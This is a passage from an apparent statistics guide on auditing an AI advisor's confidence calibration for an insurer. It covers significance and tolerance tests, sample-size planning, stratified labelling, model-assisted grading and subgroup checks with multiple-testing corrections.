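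Choosing the number of bins for T-Cal requires an assumption about how smoothly the calibration gap changes with confidence. If the gap changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in confidence, the number of bins should grow in proportion to n^(2/5), which suggests about 15 bins for 1,000 cases. T-Cal can then reliably detect errors larger than a constant times n^(−2/5), and Lee and colleagues prove that no test can improve on that rate over all patterns this smooth. Detecting an error half as large therefore takes 5.7 times as many cases, compared with four times for the overall gap.

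Auditors rarely know how smooth the gap is, so the adaptive version tries 2, 4, 8 and more bins and rejects if any of these tests does. It divides the permitted false-alarm rate among the tests. For 1,000 cases, it runs 18 tests, each at a level of 0.05/18. The smallest error it is sure to detect is slightly larger than it would be if the auditor knew the smoothness.

The published formula for the rejection limit guarantees the false-alarm rate, but it sets the limit very high. With 1,000 cases and 15 bins, the typical gap would have to be about 16 points to reach it. If the confidences were spread evenly from 0 to 1, simulation would give a limit of about 4 points. Lee and colleagues recommend resampling for this reason.

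*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* offers two tests based on rankECE, which multiplies the errors of cases with neighbouring confidences and needs no bins. One test keeps the false-alarm rate within the chosen limit at any sample size but is often conservative, while the other is accurate only in large samples. With 1,000 cases and confidences spread roughly like the insurer's, the large-sample test would reject the hypothesis of perfect calibration only if the typical gap were at least about 9 points. RankECE uses only neighbouring pairs, whereas T-Cal uses every pair in a bin.

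T-Cal is not the best choice for the insurer, whose advisor states only five values. With one bin per value, the statistic is 0.00089, with a p-value of about 0.08, so the test would not reject calibration. Unlike the chi-square test, T-Cal does not divide each squared gap by its variance, so noise at 0.55 and 0.65 obscures the clearer evidence at 0.85 and 0.95. Lee and colleagues switch to tests based on the binomial distribution when a model uses a limited number of values. For the insurer, such tests give p-values of about 0.007 at 0.85 and 0.005 at 0.95. Both are below 0.01, the limit for each of five tests to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 0.05.

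The p-values for this one record range from 0.00006 to 0.08. An auditor who tried every test could report whichever conclusion she preferred, so she should name her tests before she sees the outcomes. For an advisor that states its confidence in a few round numbers, the overall gap and the per-level chi-square complement each other well. If she uses both, she should compare each p-value with 0.025.

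### Why some miscalibration escapes every test

Unless the auditor assumes that miscalibration varies smoothly with confidence, she cannot rule out an advisor that alternates between overconfidence and underconfidence so rapidly along the confidence scale that no finite record would reveal the pattern. Lee and colleagues prove this for patterns that are continuous but otherwise unrestricted. However many cases she collects, any test with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% will miss some patterns with a calibration error of 0.1 about 95% of the time, so against those patterns it does about as well as rejecting one advisor in 20 at random.

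As with estimating the ECE, the problem disappears if the advisor uses only a few values. It also disappears if the auditor tests the distance from calibration instead of the ECE. Small changes to the stated confidences would correct a rapid zigzag, so its distance is small and the test does not have to detect it. Hu and colleagues show that an auditor can detect distances down to a constant times 1/√n without assuming smoothness.

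### Recommendations from the same conversation

All the p-values so far treat the 1,000 recommendations as independent, but the recommendations come from 400 conversations. If the advisor misreads a policy document in one conversation, it may get every recommendation in that conversation wrong. Each conversation is therefore a cluster, a set of recommendations whose errors may be related.

Suppose a conversation contains m recommendations, each error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation r. The variance of their sum is

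mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ² [1 + (m − 1)r].

The factor in brackets is the design effect, the amount by which clustering multiplies the variance. With 2.5 recommendations per conversation and an assumed correlation of 0.2, it is 1 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 1.3. The 1,000 recommendations therefore provide as much information about the overall gap as about 770 independent ones (1,000/1.3).

Standard errors grow by the square root of the design effect, so z moves from −3.07 to −3.07/√1.3 = −2.69, with a p-value of 0.007. Dividing the chi-square total by 1.3 gives 15.6, with a p-value of 0.008. This second correction is rough, because errors in the same conversation can also be correlated across confidence levels. Both p-values are still below 0.025.

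When conversations contain different numbers of recommendations, setting m to the average number per conversation understates the design effect. The formula should use the average size, in recommendations, of the conversation that a randomly chosen recommendation belongs to. If 200 conversations had one recommendation and 200 had four, the average per conversation would still be 2.5, but m would be (200 × 1² + 200 × 4²)/1,000 = 3.4. The design effect would be 1.48 and z would be −2.52.

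With 400 conversations, the auditor does not have to assume a value for r. She can add up the errors v − y within each conversation and estimate the standard error from how much the 400 totals vary. This accounts for any correlation within conversations, but not for errors shared between them, as when one new type of fraud causes errors in dozens of conversations during the same week. If that is likely, she should use larger clusters, such as weeks or branches, though the standard error becomes unreliable when there are only a few clusters.

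### "Not rejected" does not mean "calibrated"

Suppose the insurer had audited only 100 recommendations and found the same gap of 0.038. After the correction for clusters, z would be −0.85 and the p-value 0.40. The auditor would not reject perfect calibration, but the 95% interval for the gap would run from −0.056 to 0.132, so the advisor could still be overconfident by 13 percentage points.

Lee and colleagues stress that failing to reject calibration means only that the test found no significant evidence of miscalibration. They add that users may treat the model as calibrated in the meantime. That would be a poor rule for an insurer, because any advisor could pass if the audit were small enough.

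A rejection can be just as uninformative in a large sample. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues tested image classifiers on 40,000 photographs and rejected a model with an ECE of 0.46%. Sun and colleagues, with 100 questions, could not reject a language model with an ECE of 13.9%. Few advisors are perfectly calibrated, so with enough cases an auditor will reject almost all of them. A rejection therefore doesn't show whether the error is small enough for the insurer to accept.

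### Three verdicts

A tolerance test compares the interval for the gap with the tolerance, the largest gap that the auditor decided in advance to accept. If the tolerance is 0.05 in either direction, the verdict is:

- **Within** if the whole interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05.
- **Beyond** if the whole interval lies above 0.05 or below −0.05.
- **Undecided** if the interval includes either limit.

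For the insurer, the standard error of the gap is 0.0133 if the cases are independent and 0.0152 after multiplying by √1.3. We calculate it from the observed shares because the interval, unlike the z-test, does not assume that the stated confidences are correct. The 95% interval is 0.038 ± 0.030, or 0.008 to 0.068. It excludes zero, so the advisor is significantly overconfident, but it includes 0.05, so the audit is inconclusive.

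Significance and tolerance are separate questions, as a few possible results show. All the intervals below use the same spread and correction for clusters:

| Cases | Gap | 95% interval | Different from zero? | Verdict at a tolerance of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.038 | −0.056 to 0.132 | No | Undecided |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | −0.020 to 0.040 | No | Within |
| 1,000 | 0.038 | 0.008 to 0.068 | Yes | Undecided |
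| 1,000 | 0.090 | 0.060 to 0.120 | Yes | Beyond |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.011 to 0.029 | Yes | Within |

With a 95% interval, an advisor whose true gap is outside the tolerance has at most about a 2.5% chance of being declared within it. This puts the burden of proof on the advisor, whereas a test of perfect calibration puts it on the auditor. If the verdict is undecided, the auditor needs more cases, and how many depends on which verdict the auditor hopes to reach.

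Opposite gaps can cancel and leave the overall gap within the tolerance, so the auditor may want a tolerance for the ECE as well. The ECE is never larger than the typical gap (the square root of the squared error), and the insurer's interval for the typical gap ended at 0.054. That is above 0.05 even before any correction for clusters, so this test is undecided too.

Hu and colleagues define a similar tolerant test for the distance from calibration. The test must usually accept when the distance is below a lower threshold and reject when it is above an upper one. Between the two, either answer counts as correct. If the test uses the smooth calibration error, the upper threshold must be at least four times the lower one, because that error only approximates the distance. Lee and colleagues also extend T-Cal to allow a small error, but the permitted error shrinks as the record grows, so an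 insurer could not fix it at 0.05.

### Setting the tolerance

A tolerance should reflect the harm a wrong confidence would cause. Van Calster and colleagues describe how doctors derive a decision threshold from such harms. For the ovarian tumour model ADNEX, doctors often recommend advanced surgery when the probability of malignancy is at least 10%. This means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%, so people who face the same decision may weigh the possible harms very differently.

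The insurer pays 1 unit for a check and 5 for a wrong recommendation that goes undetected, so its threshold is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. At a stated confidence of 0.85, skipping the check is still the better choice if the advisor is overconfident by up to 5 points. At 0.75, checking is still better unless the advisor is underconfident by more than 5 points. A tolerance of 0.05 at these two levels is therefore the point where miscalibration would make the reviewer's decision wrong.

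This tolerance is sensitive to the costs. If a missed error cost 4 units, the threshold would be 0.75 and the tolerance at 0.85 would be 0.10. If it cost 6, the tolerance would be 0.017. When managers disagree about the costs, the auditor can report the verdict for each value. The measured gap at 0.85 is 0.06. Even if the cases are independent, its 95% interval is 0.014 to 0.106, which includes all three tolerances, so the verdict is undecided at each of them.

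Miscalibration can also cost money without making any decision wrong. At a stated confidence of 0.95, the reviewer was right to skip the checks, but she let through 20 errors instead of the expected 10, which cost an extra 50 units. An insurer that uses the stated confidences to set aside money for errors could base its tolerance on the size of these unexpected losses. Each percentage point of overconfidence adds 0.05 units to the average loss on an unchecked claim, so a limit of 0.25 units per claim again gives a tolerance of 0.05, which here applies to the average gap over all unchecked claims.

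The insurer has to set the tolerance before anyone sees the outcomes, whichever method it uses. The interval for the overall gap ends at 0.068, so choosing a tolerance of 0.07 afterwards would turn an undecided audit into a pass.

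## How many decisions an audit needs

The insurer's 1,000 recommendations were too few to show whether the advisor's overall gap was within the tolerance of 0.05. An auditor can foresee this by calculating how many cases she needs before she collects any data. The number depends on the size of the gap that matters and how often she is willing to be wrong.

### One confidence level

The auditor examines the cases where the advisor states a confidence v, which we assume for now are independent. She accepts a 5% chance of rejecting a calibrated advisor and wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of a given size. That 80% is the test's power, so the test will miss one in five advisors with that gap.

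If the advisor is calibrated, the share right varies around v with a standard error of √(v(1 − v)/n), and she rejects calibration when the share is more than 1.96 standard errors from v. If the true share is p, the observed share varies around p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). It falls beyond the rejection limit 80% of the time if that limit is 0.84 of these standard errors from p. The distance from v to p must therefore cover both stretches:

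|v − p| = 1.96 √(v(1 − v)/n) + 0.84 √(p(1 − p)/n).

Solving for n gives

n = [1.96 √(v(1 − v)) + 0.84 √(p(1 − p))]² / (v − p)².

For an advisor that states 0.90 and is right 80% of the time, the top of the fraction is (0.588 + 0.337)² = 0.855 and the bottom is 0.01, so the auditor needs 86 cases. If the advisor is instead right 85% of the time, she needs 316, because halving the gap between stated confidence and accuracy roughly quadruples the number of cases.

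The insurer had 300 cases at 0.85, where the gap was 0.06. By the formula, an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size requires 302 cases, so the insurer had almost exactly enough. At 0.55 it had only 100 cases, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.14, so the 0.01 gap it found there is very weak evidence about the advisor's calibration.

### Showing that the gap is small

An insurer that wants to rely on the advisor has to show that the gap is within the tolerance, which usually takes more cases than detecting a large gap. The whole interval for the gap must lie between −0.05 and 0.05. A calibrated advisor can fail this test through bad luck in either direction, so for 80% power the auditor allows a 10% chance of failure on each side, which corresponds to 1.28 standard errors. With a 90% interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors each way, the number for an advisor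 that states 0.90 is

n = 0.90 × 0.10 × (1.645 + 1.28)² / 0.05² ≈ 309.

With a 90% interval, an advisor whose gap is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. The 95% interval used for the insurer's verdict halves that chance and raises the number of decisions needed to 379.

These figures assume that the advisor is exactly calibrated. If it is overconfident by two points, it is only three points below the tolerance, and the audit needs 726 cases with the 90% interval. If it is overconfident by three points, the audit needs 1,749. The number grows without bound as the true gap approaches the tolerance.

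The same calculation explains the insurer's undecided verdict. For the overall gap, with a 95% interval and the allowance of 1.3 for related errors within conversations, about 840 recommendations, fewer than the insurer had, would have given a calibrated advisor an 80% chance of being declared within the tolerance. But if the true gap is the 0.038 the insurer measured, the same chance requires about 12,600. Correcting the advisor's confidences and auditing the corrected version on new cases would probably be cheaper than collecting that many.

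### Confidences near 1

The formulas treat the number of errors as roughly normally distributed, which is inaccurate when errors are rare. Suppose an advisor states 0.99 in 100 cases. If it is calibrated, it makes one error on average, with a standard deviation of about one, so three errors count as significant under the normal approximation. Yet a calibrated advisor makes three or more errors in 7.9% of such records, about three times the 2.5% intended for that side of the test. The auditor should instead add up the exact binomial probabilities, which raises the threshold for significance to four errors.

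Sample size calculations go wrong in the same way. To detect with 80% power that an advisor stating 0.99 is right only 95% of the time, the normal formula gives 90 cases, but the exact power with 90 is 66%. Power reaches 80% at 109 cases, then drops to 65% at 110, because the number of errors needed to reject the stated 0.99 rises from four to five. Power rises and falls like this whenever error counts are small, so an auditor should calculate it for a range of sample sizes.

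If an advisor's true error rate is e, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. When the record contains no errors, setting this to 0.05 gives an upper 95% limit for e of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 100 recommendations without an error, the error rate could still be 3%, three times what a confidence of 0.99 implies. Ruling out an error rate above 2% takes 149 cases without an error. But an advisor that is right 99% of the time has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 149 cases, so a plan that requires a perfect record would usually fail a calibrated advisor. A larger sample that allows a few errors is fairer.

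Exact methods matter even at a stated confidence of 0.95 when the audit aims to show that the gap between confidence and the true share of correct answers is within 0.05. Underconfidence can't exceed 0.05 at that level, so the audit only needs to test for overconfidence. The normal formula gives 118 cases if it uses the variance at a true share of 0.95, but 184 if its false-pass limit uses the variance at 0.90, the lowest share within the tolerance.

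### Several levels

An auditor who tests every confidence level separately is more likely to get a false alarm. She can divide the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of levels, which makes each test stricter. The table gives the number of independent cases needed at each level for 80% power to detect overconfidence. The last column gives the number needed to show, with a 90% interval, that a calibrated advisor's accuracy is within 0.05 of its stated confidence.

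| Stated confidence | Gap 0.10, one level | Gap 0.05, one level | Gap 0.05, five levels | Gap 0.05, ten levels | Within 0.05, one level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 191 | 761 | 1,130 | 1,288 | 823 |
| 0.70 | 172 | 676 | 1,001 | 1,140 | 720 |
| 0.80 | 137 | 528 | 779 | 885 | 549 |
| 0.90 | 86 | 316 | 461 | 523 | 309 |
| 0.95 | 53 | 185 | 265 | 299 | Exact method |

To detect a gap of 0.05 at each of the five confidence levels, the insurer would need about 4,000 recommendations if it could choose how many to take at each level. If it took them as they came, it would need 11,600, because the 0.55 level requires 1,160 and only a tenth of recommendations have that confidence. Detecting an overall gap of 0.05 takes only 506 recommendations. Most audits have enough data to estimate the overall gap well, but the gap at each level only roughly.

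All of these numbers need to be multiplied by the design effect, which accounts for related errors within a conversation. A design effect of 1.3 raises the 316 cases to 411. The design effect for a single level should count only the recommendations at that level in the same conversation, so it will often be smaller.

Errors in the recorded outcomes also raise the number of cases an audit needs. For the clerk who flips 3% of the labels, the correction that Choi and colleagues derive multiplies the variance by 1.13. The flipped labels also make the recorded outcomes vary more than the true outcomes. At a true share of 0.90, the two effects together raise the number of cases by 37%, even if the auditor knows the clerk's error rate exactly.

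A common rule of thumb for validating clinical prediction models is to include at least 100 patients who had the outcome and 100 who did not, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. The evaluation of the ovarian tumour model ADNEX, with 434 malignant and 460 benign tumours, meets both standards, as does the insurer's record, with 253 wrong recommendations and 747 right ones. But these minimums are the same whatever the tolerance. The insurer would expect 100 wrong recommendations in a sample of about 395, and the interval for the advisor's overall gap would then extend 4.7 points each way. With a tolerance of 5 points, the advisor could pass only if its measured gap were almost zero.

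### What the theoretical rates mean

Theorists ask how quickly the required number of cases grows as the error to be detected, ε, shrinks. Their answers leave out constant factors.

| Task | Cases required | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a calibrated advisor from one whose lower distance from calibration is at least ε | About 1/ε² | 4 times as many |
| Do the same for convolved ECE or surrogate interval calibration error | At least about 1/ε^2.5 | At least about 5.7 times as many |
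| Keep the distance measured in the sample from exceeding the true distance by more than ε | About 1/ε³ | 8 times as many |
| Estimate the true distance to within ε in both directions, with K kinds of case | At least about √K/ε; K/ε² is enough | 2 to 4 times as many |

Hu and colleagues prove the results in the first two rows. Convolved ECE adds random noise to the confidences before comparing them with outcomes. Surrogate interval calibration error, from *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, uses randomly shifted bins and adds a penalty for their width. The 1/ε^2.5 result doesn't apply to ordinary binned ECE with a fixed number of bins.

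The proof of that result uses an advisor that states t evenly spaced confidences between 1/3 and 2/3 and is off by about 1/t at each, in a random direction. If all the gaps had the same sign, the auditor could add them up and detect them with about t² cases. Because the signs are random, the gaps largely cancel when added, so she has to test whether the squared gaps are slightly larger than chance would produce. That takes about √t times as many cases, for a total of about t^2.5, or 1/ε^2.5, since ε is about 1/t.

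Hu and colleagues also simulated an advisor that was always correct one percentage point more often than its stated confidence. For each calibration measure, they recorded the smallest of five error thresholds, from 0.01 to 0.10, at which a test accepted the advisor in most of 100 runs. With 65 cases, that threshold was 0.07 for the smooth calibration error and 0.10 for convolved ECE. With 1,025 cases, the thresholds were 0.01 and 0.05, so the convolved ECE test was still much less precise.

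The last two rows of the table, from Qiao, concern the distance that takes each case's features into account. This distance can easily look too small in a sample. When nearly every case is unique, the auditor sees only one outcome for each and can regroup the cases to fit chance outcomes. A large distance in a big sample is therefore good evidence of miscalibration, but a small one is only weak evidence of good calibration. With 10,000 kinds of case and ε = 0.05, the lower bound in the last row is about 2,000 cases and the upper bound about 4 million, ignoring constant factors. An auditor of real conversations, where cases rarely repeat, should not try to estimate this distance.

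These rates leave out constant factors, so they can't be used as sample sizes. For ε = 0.05, 1/ε² is 400, but the number of decisions needed could be a small fraction or a large multiple of that. The formula for a single confidence level also scales as 1/ε², but with known constants, and for a gap of 0.05 the one-level column of the earlier table ranges from 0.46/ε² to 1.9/ε². Hu and colleagues also require their test to be right only two times in three. They note that repeating it on fresh samples and taking a majority vote makes it more reliable, but reaching 95% this way would take roughly 20 such samples. The rates are useful for judging how many more decisions a stricter standard requires, and for seeing that this number grows faster for some measures than for others.

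### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose the insurer has 50,000 new recommendations, with the same mix of confidences as before, and can afford 500 investigations. It knows the stated confidence in every case, so it can decide how many to investigate at each level. Choi and colleagues study this design, called stratified sampling, for estimating accuracy. The estimate is

share right = Σ wⱼ θ̂ⱼ,

where wⱼ is the fraction of all cases at level j and θ̂ⱼ is the share right among those investigated there. Its variance is

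Σ wⱼ² (1 − nⱼ/Nⱼ) Sⱼ² / nⱼ,

where nⱼ of the Nⱼ cases at that level are investigated and Sⱼ² is the variance of their outcomes, close to θⱼ(1 − θⱼ). The method works even if the confidences are badly calibrated, because they serve only to sort the cases. And since the mean stated confidence of all 50,000 cases is known, subtracting the estimated share right from it gives the overall calibration gap with the same standard error.

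There are three obvious ways to divide the 500 investigations. The insurer could investigate the same number at each level, or follow each level's share of the cases. It could also use Neyman allocation, which makes nⱼ proportional to wⱼSⱼ and so takes more cases where outcomes are harder to predict. If the true shares are those in its first record, the results are:

| Allocation | Cases at 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | Standard error, overall gap | Standard error at 0.55 | Standard error at 0.85 |
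|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 2.0 points | 5.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Proportional | 50, 75, 125, 150, 100 | 1.9 points | 7.0 points | 3.3 points |
| Neyman | 60, 86, 135, 147, 72 | 1.9 points | 6.4 points | 3.4 points |

The choice of rule hardly matters for the overall gap here, but it matters more for individual confidence levels. If the insurer cares most about the 0.85 level, where overconfidence changes the reviewer's decision, it should audit more decisions at that level than any of these rules suggests.

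Equal allocation does much worse when most confidences fall in one range. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5, whose accuracy on their MMLU-Pro questions was 80.54%. They sorted its answers into confidence bands, revealed the correct answers to only some of the questions, and repeated each audit 5,000 times. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation. Equal allocation put most of its labels in bands that held few answers. A simple random sample of 200 would have a standard error of about 2.8 points, so proportional allocation needs about a fifth fewer labels for the same precision.

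The Neyman figure is an ideal, because the auditor would need to know the variances before seeing any outcomes. In practice, the auditor labels a pilot sample of ten cases at each level, estimates the variances, and divides the remaining labels accordingly. If all ten pilot cases at a level were right, the estimated variance would be zero and that level would get almost no further labels, so Choi and colleagues add half a right answer and half a wrong one before calculating the variance.

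The two stages can't simply be pooled. A lucky pilot leads to fewer labels at that level, so its luck would keep too much weight in the average. Choi and colleagues instead count the pilot cases as themselves and use the second sample to estimate only the cases that the pilot left out:

θ̂ⱼ = [right answers in the pilot + (Nⱼ − mⱼ) × share right in the second sample] / Nⱼ,

where mⱼ is the size of the pilot. This estimate is unbiased however the pilot turns out.

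An auditor who distrusts approximations can use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any pattern of outcomes. Under proportional allocation, it guarantees that the estimate is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of labels is at least ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% probability, the auditor needs 738 labels, compared with 273 under the normal approximation for the insurer's mix of cases. In the simulations, errors larger than ε were always rarer than the guarantee allowed, so the auditor may not need many of the extra labels.

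### Combining human and model labels

A model grader can judge all 50,000 recommendations cheaply, but the results must be corrected for its errors. The grader in the earlier example accepted 95% of right recommendations and 30% of wrong ones. At a confidence of 0.85, using the 100 human labels alone gave a standard error of 4.1 points, and correcting the grader's results by its error rates gave a larger one.

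Prediction-powered inference, one of the methods that Choi and colleagues review, uses the labels differently. The auditor takes the grader's acceptance rate over all cases and adds the average difference between the human label and the grader's verdict in a random sample:

share right = mean verdict, all cases + mean (label − verdict), labelled cases.

The second term removes the grader's bias, whatever its cause. With many grader verdicts, almost all the remaining variance comes from cases where the person and the grader disagree. Here 3.95% of cases are right recommendations that the grader rejects, and 6.3% are wrong ones that it accepts. The difference between the person's label and the grader's verdict has a variance of 0.102, so 100 labels give a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. The labels alone have a variance of 0.166, so without the grader the auditor would need 163 labels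 for the same precision.

If the grader is poor, the differences can vary more than the labels do, which makes the estimate worse than one that ignores the grader. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by multiplying the verdicts by a weight that depends on how closely they follow the labels. In this example the best weight is 0.71, which lowers the standard error to 3.0 points, the same as 186 labels would give without the grader. But the auditor has to estimate the weight from the same labels, and Choi and colleagues cite research showing that this adds substantial uncertainty when there are few labels. Fixing the weight in advance from older data is safer for an audit with 20 or 30 labels per level.

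The grader's price also matters. The correction by error rates could save human labels in six pairings of a model with a grader. For each pairing, Choi and colleagues calculated the price of a human label above which the saving exceeds the cost of the grader's verdicts. These prices ranged from $0.09, for GPT-5.5 grading the small model Llama 3.1 8B, to $21.55. An insurance investigation usually costs more than that, so the insurer's main concern is whether the grader can tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

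### Telling two advisors apart

An insurer choosing between two advisors may only need to know which is better calibrated. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how many labels this takes for three pairs of language models, with about 8 billion parameters per model. One model in each pair was the base version, trained only to predict text, and the other had further training to follow instructions. The base versions were better calibrated on all three sets of multiple-choice questions. For each sample size, the researchers drew 1,000 random subsets and compared the two models' ECEs, using ten equal-width bins, to find the smallest size at which the base version had the lower ECE in at least about 97.5% of the subsets.

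The average was between 48 and 197 questions in eight of the nine comparisons, and 750 in the ninth. Most of the variation reflects how different the models were. The average was 48 for the Llama pair on the MMLU benchmark, with ECEs of 0.009 and 0.261, and 750 for the Ministral pair on CommonsenseQA, with ECEs of 0.135 and 0.169.

These numbers are too low for planning an audit. Kong and colleagues drew their subsets without replacement from fixed sets of questions, and CommonsenseQA had only 1,221. Subsets of 750 overlap heavily, so they vary less than fresh samples would. After a standard correction, the estimate for the same reliability is about 1,950 new questions. The criterion is also lenient, since it is met if the better model usually comes out ahead. To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level in a single sample, an auditor would need about twice as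 many questions again.

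## Checking subgroups and high-stakes cases

When the insurer's advisor stated a confidence of 0.95, it was right in 180 of 200 cases, a gap of 0.05. That average is far from the gap in either the 60 high-stakes claims or the other 140 cases. A calibrated advisor would have been right on about 57 of the high-stakes claims, but this one was right on 48, a gap of 0.15. In the other cases it was right 132 times, against an expected 133, so it was almost perfectly calibrated there.

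Chance is a poor explanation for the high-stakes result, since a calibrated advisor would make 12 or more errors in 60 such cases only about 4 times in 100,000. The evidence that the gap exceeds the tolerance of 0.05 is weaker. If the claims are independent, an advisor overconfident by exactly 0.05 would make 12 or more errors 1.5% of the time. That is below the 2.5% limit, so the verdict is "beyond". But with a design effect of 1.3 to account for related errors within a conversation, the figure rises to about 3% and the verdict becomes "undecided".

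Suppose a missed error on a high-stakes claim costs 15 units instead of 5. Skipping the check then makes sense only if the recommendation's chance of being right is above 1 − 1/15 = 0.933. A reviewer who believes the stated 0.95 skips all 60 checks, because she expects to lose 3 × 15 = 45 units and the checks would cost 60. She actually loses 180. The higher cost also shrinks the tolerance for overconfidence to 0.95 − 0.933 = 0.017. The claims that need the most precise audit often have the fewest records, and here the auditor would need about 1,300 high-stakes cases to have an 80% chance of showing that a calibrated advisor is within this tolerance, with a 5% chance of a false pass.

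### Calibration within groups

Conditional calibration means calibration within a defined set of cases. If g is 1 for cases in the group and 0 for all others, the condition is

E[y | v, g = 1] = v

for every confidence value v that the advisor uses in that group. Multicalibration requires this for every group in a chosen collection at once, and the groups may overlap. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures the failure by the worst group:

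multicalibration error = max over g of Σ_v P(g, v) × |gap(g, v)|.

Here P(g, v) is the share of all cases that belong to group g and have confidence v, and gap(g, v) is the calibration gap among those cases.

The factor P(g, v) gives small groups little weight. The high-stakes claims at 0.95 are 6% of the insurer's record, so they contribute only 0.06 × 0.15 = 0.009. If the collection includes the group of all cases, that group contributes 0.038, so an auditor who looked only at the maximum could easily overlook the high-stakes claims.

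Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, compare each group's error with its own noise instead. Their error measure, the Kuiper metric, is the cutoff calibration error calculated within the group. They divide it by

σ = √Σvᵢ(1 − vᵢ) / n,

the standard error that the group's gap would have if the advisor were calibrated. For the whole record, this gives 0.038/0.0124 = 3.1. For the high-stakes claims at 0.95, it gives 0.15/0.028 = 5.3, so this group now stands out. In a calibrated group the ratio averages at most about 1.6. Multiplying the largest ratio by the noise of the whole record puts it back on the scale of a gap, here 0.066. In their experiments, the measure became noisy when they left out the division by σ.

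### Naming the groups before looking

The auditor should fix the groups, the definition of "high-stakes" and the tolerance for each group before she opens the outcome file. She might define high-stakes cases as injury claims above a fixed sum. The definition must not depend on what happened afterwards, because one such as "claims that led to a complaint" would select for cases the advisor got wrong.

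The groups can overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a question about a medical regulation, which belongs to both medicine and law. If the records have no topic labels, the paper suggests grouping questions with similar content.

Some groups are worth checking even though group membership should not affect the answer. *Calibrated?* (2026) added harmless mentions of a patient's sexual orientation or religion to medical questions. Calibration got worse even where accuracy changed only modestly, and for most models it got worse still when a question combined several cues. GPT-5.1 was the most robust model tested, but one of the sexual-orientation cues still worsened its calibration, while a mention that the patient was Catholic improved it. An auditor would be unlikely to predict these changes from the models' overall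 accuracy.

### Oversampling the high-stakes cases

Suppose the insurer again has 50,000 new recommendations and can investigate 500 of them. About 3,000 are for high-stakes claims with a stated confidence of 0.95. A simple random sample of 500 would include about 30 of these. If the advisor is right on 80% of the high-stakes claims, the standard error of the gap between confidence and accuracy for that group would be 7.3 points. The insurer could instead investigate 200 high-stakes claims and 300 of the other 47,000. This would reduce the standard error for the high-stakes group to 2.8 points, while raising the standard error of the overall gap only from 1.9 to 2.4 points.

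Estimating the overall gap then requires inverse-probability weights to correct for claims' unequal chances of being checked. Each investigated high-stakes claim represents 15 claims, and each of the others represents about 157. If the true gaps are the same as in the first record, the weighted estimate averages 0.038. Without weights it would average 0.079, because high-stakes claims make up a far larger share of the sample than of the insurer's work. The weights make no difference within the high-stakes group because they are all equal there. Guy and colleagues' measure also works on such a sample, with a version of σ that includes the weights.

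### Ten groups and their false alarms

If an auditor tests ten groups at the 5% level and the advisor is calibrated in all of them, she has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming independent tests. Suppose the insurer named the ten groups below, and the tests gave these invented p-values, apart from the first, which comes from the insurer's record:

| Rank | Group | p-value | Bonferroni limit | False-discovery limit |
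|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-stakes claims at 0.95 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | Injury claims | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | Customer writing in a second language | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | New customers | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | Commercial claims | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 | Home claims | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| 7 | Travel claims | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.035 |
| 8 | Motor claims | 0.34 | 0.005 | 0.040 |
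| 9 | Conversations of over ten messages | 0.52 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| 10 | Claims filed at weekends | 0.77 | 0.005 | 0.050 |

Without a correction, the auditor would flag five groups. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the p-value threshold to 0.005. The auditor would then flag only the high-stakes and injury claims. The correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, however the groups overlap.

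False-discovery control allows some false alarms but limits their share among the flagged groups. In Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg's 1995 procedure, the auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/10, the second with 2 × 0.05/10, and so on. She flags every group up to the last rank whose p-value is within its limit, which here is rank 4. On average, at most 5% of the groups she flags will be false alarms, provided that the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. A stricter version, which works however the groups overlap, divides each limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 = 2.93 and would flag only the high-stakes claims.

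Bonferroni suits a finding that could lead the insurer to withdraw the advisor from some claims. If the auditor is listing groups to investigate further, false-discovery control is suitable because one wasted investigation does little harm. If the high-stakes claims matter most, the auditor can reserve half of the 5% for them in advance and divide the rest among the other nine groups.

If the insurer instead wants to show that *every* group is within tolerance, the limits need no correction for multiple tests, because the insurer can make a false claim only if a faulty group passes its own test. But a calibrated advisor must then pass all ten tests. If it has an 80% chance of passing in each group, it passes in all ten only about 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires a pass rate of about 98% per group. At a stated confidence of 0.90, with a tolerance of 0.05 and a 90% interval, each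 group then needs about 560 cases instead of 309.

### Small groups

Suppose one group has 15 cases, all at a stated confidence of 0.85, and the advisor was right in 10. The gap is 0.183, but with a standard error of about 0.092 it could be mostly bad luck. Partial pooling draws such an estimate towards the overall gap:

pooled gap = w × group gap + (1 − w) × overall gap, with w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

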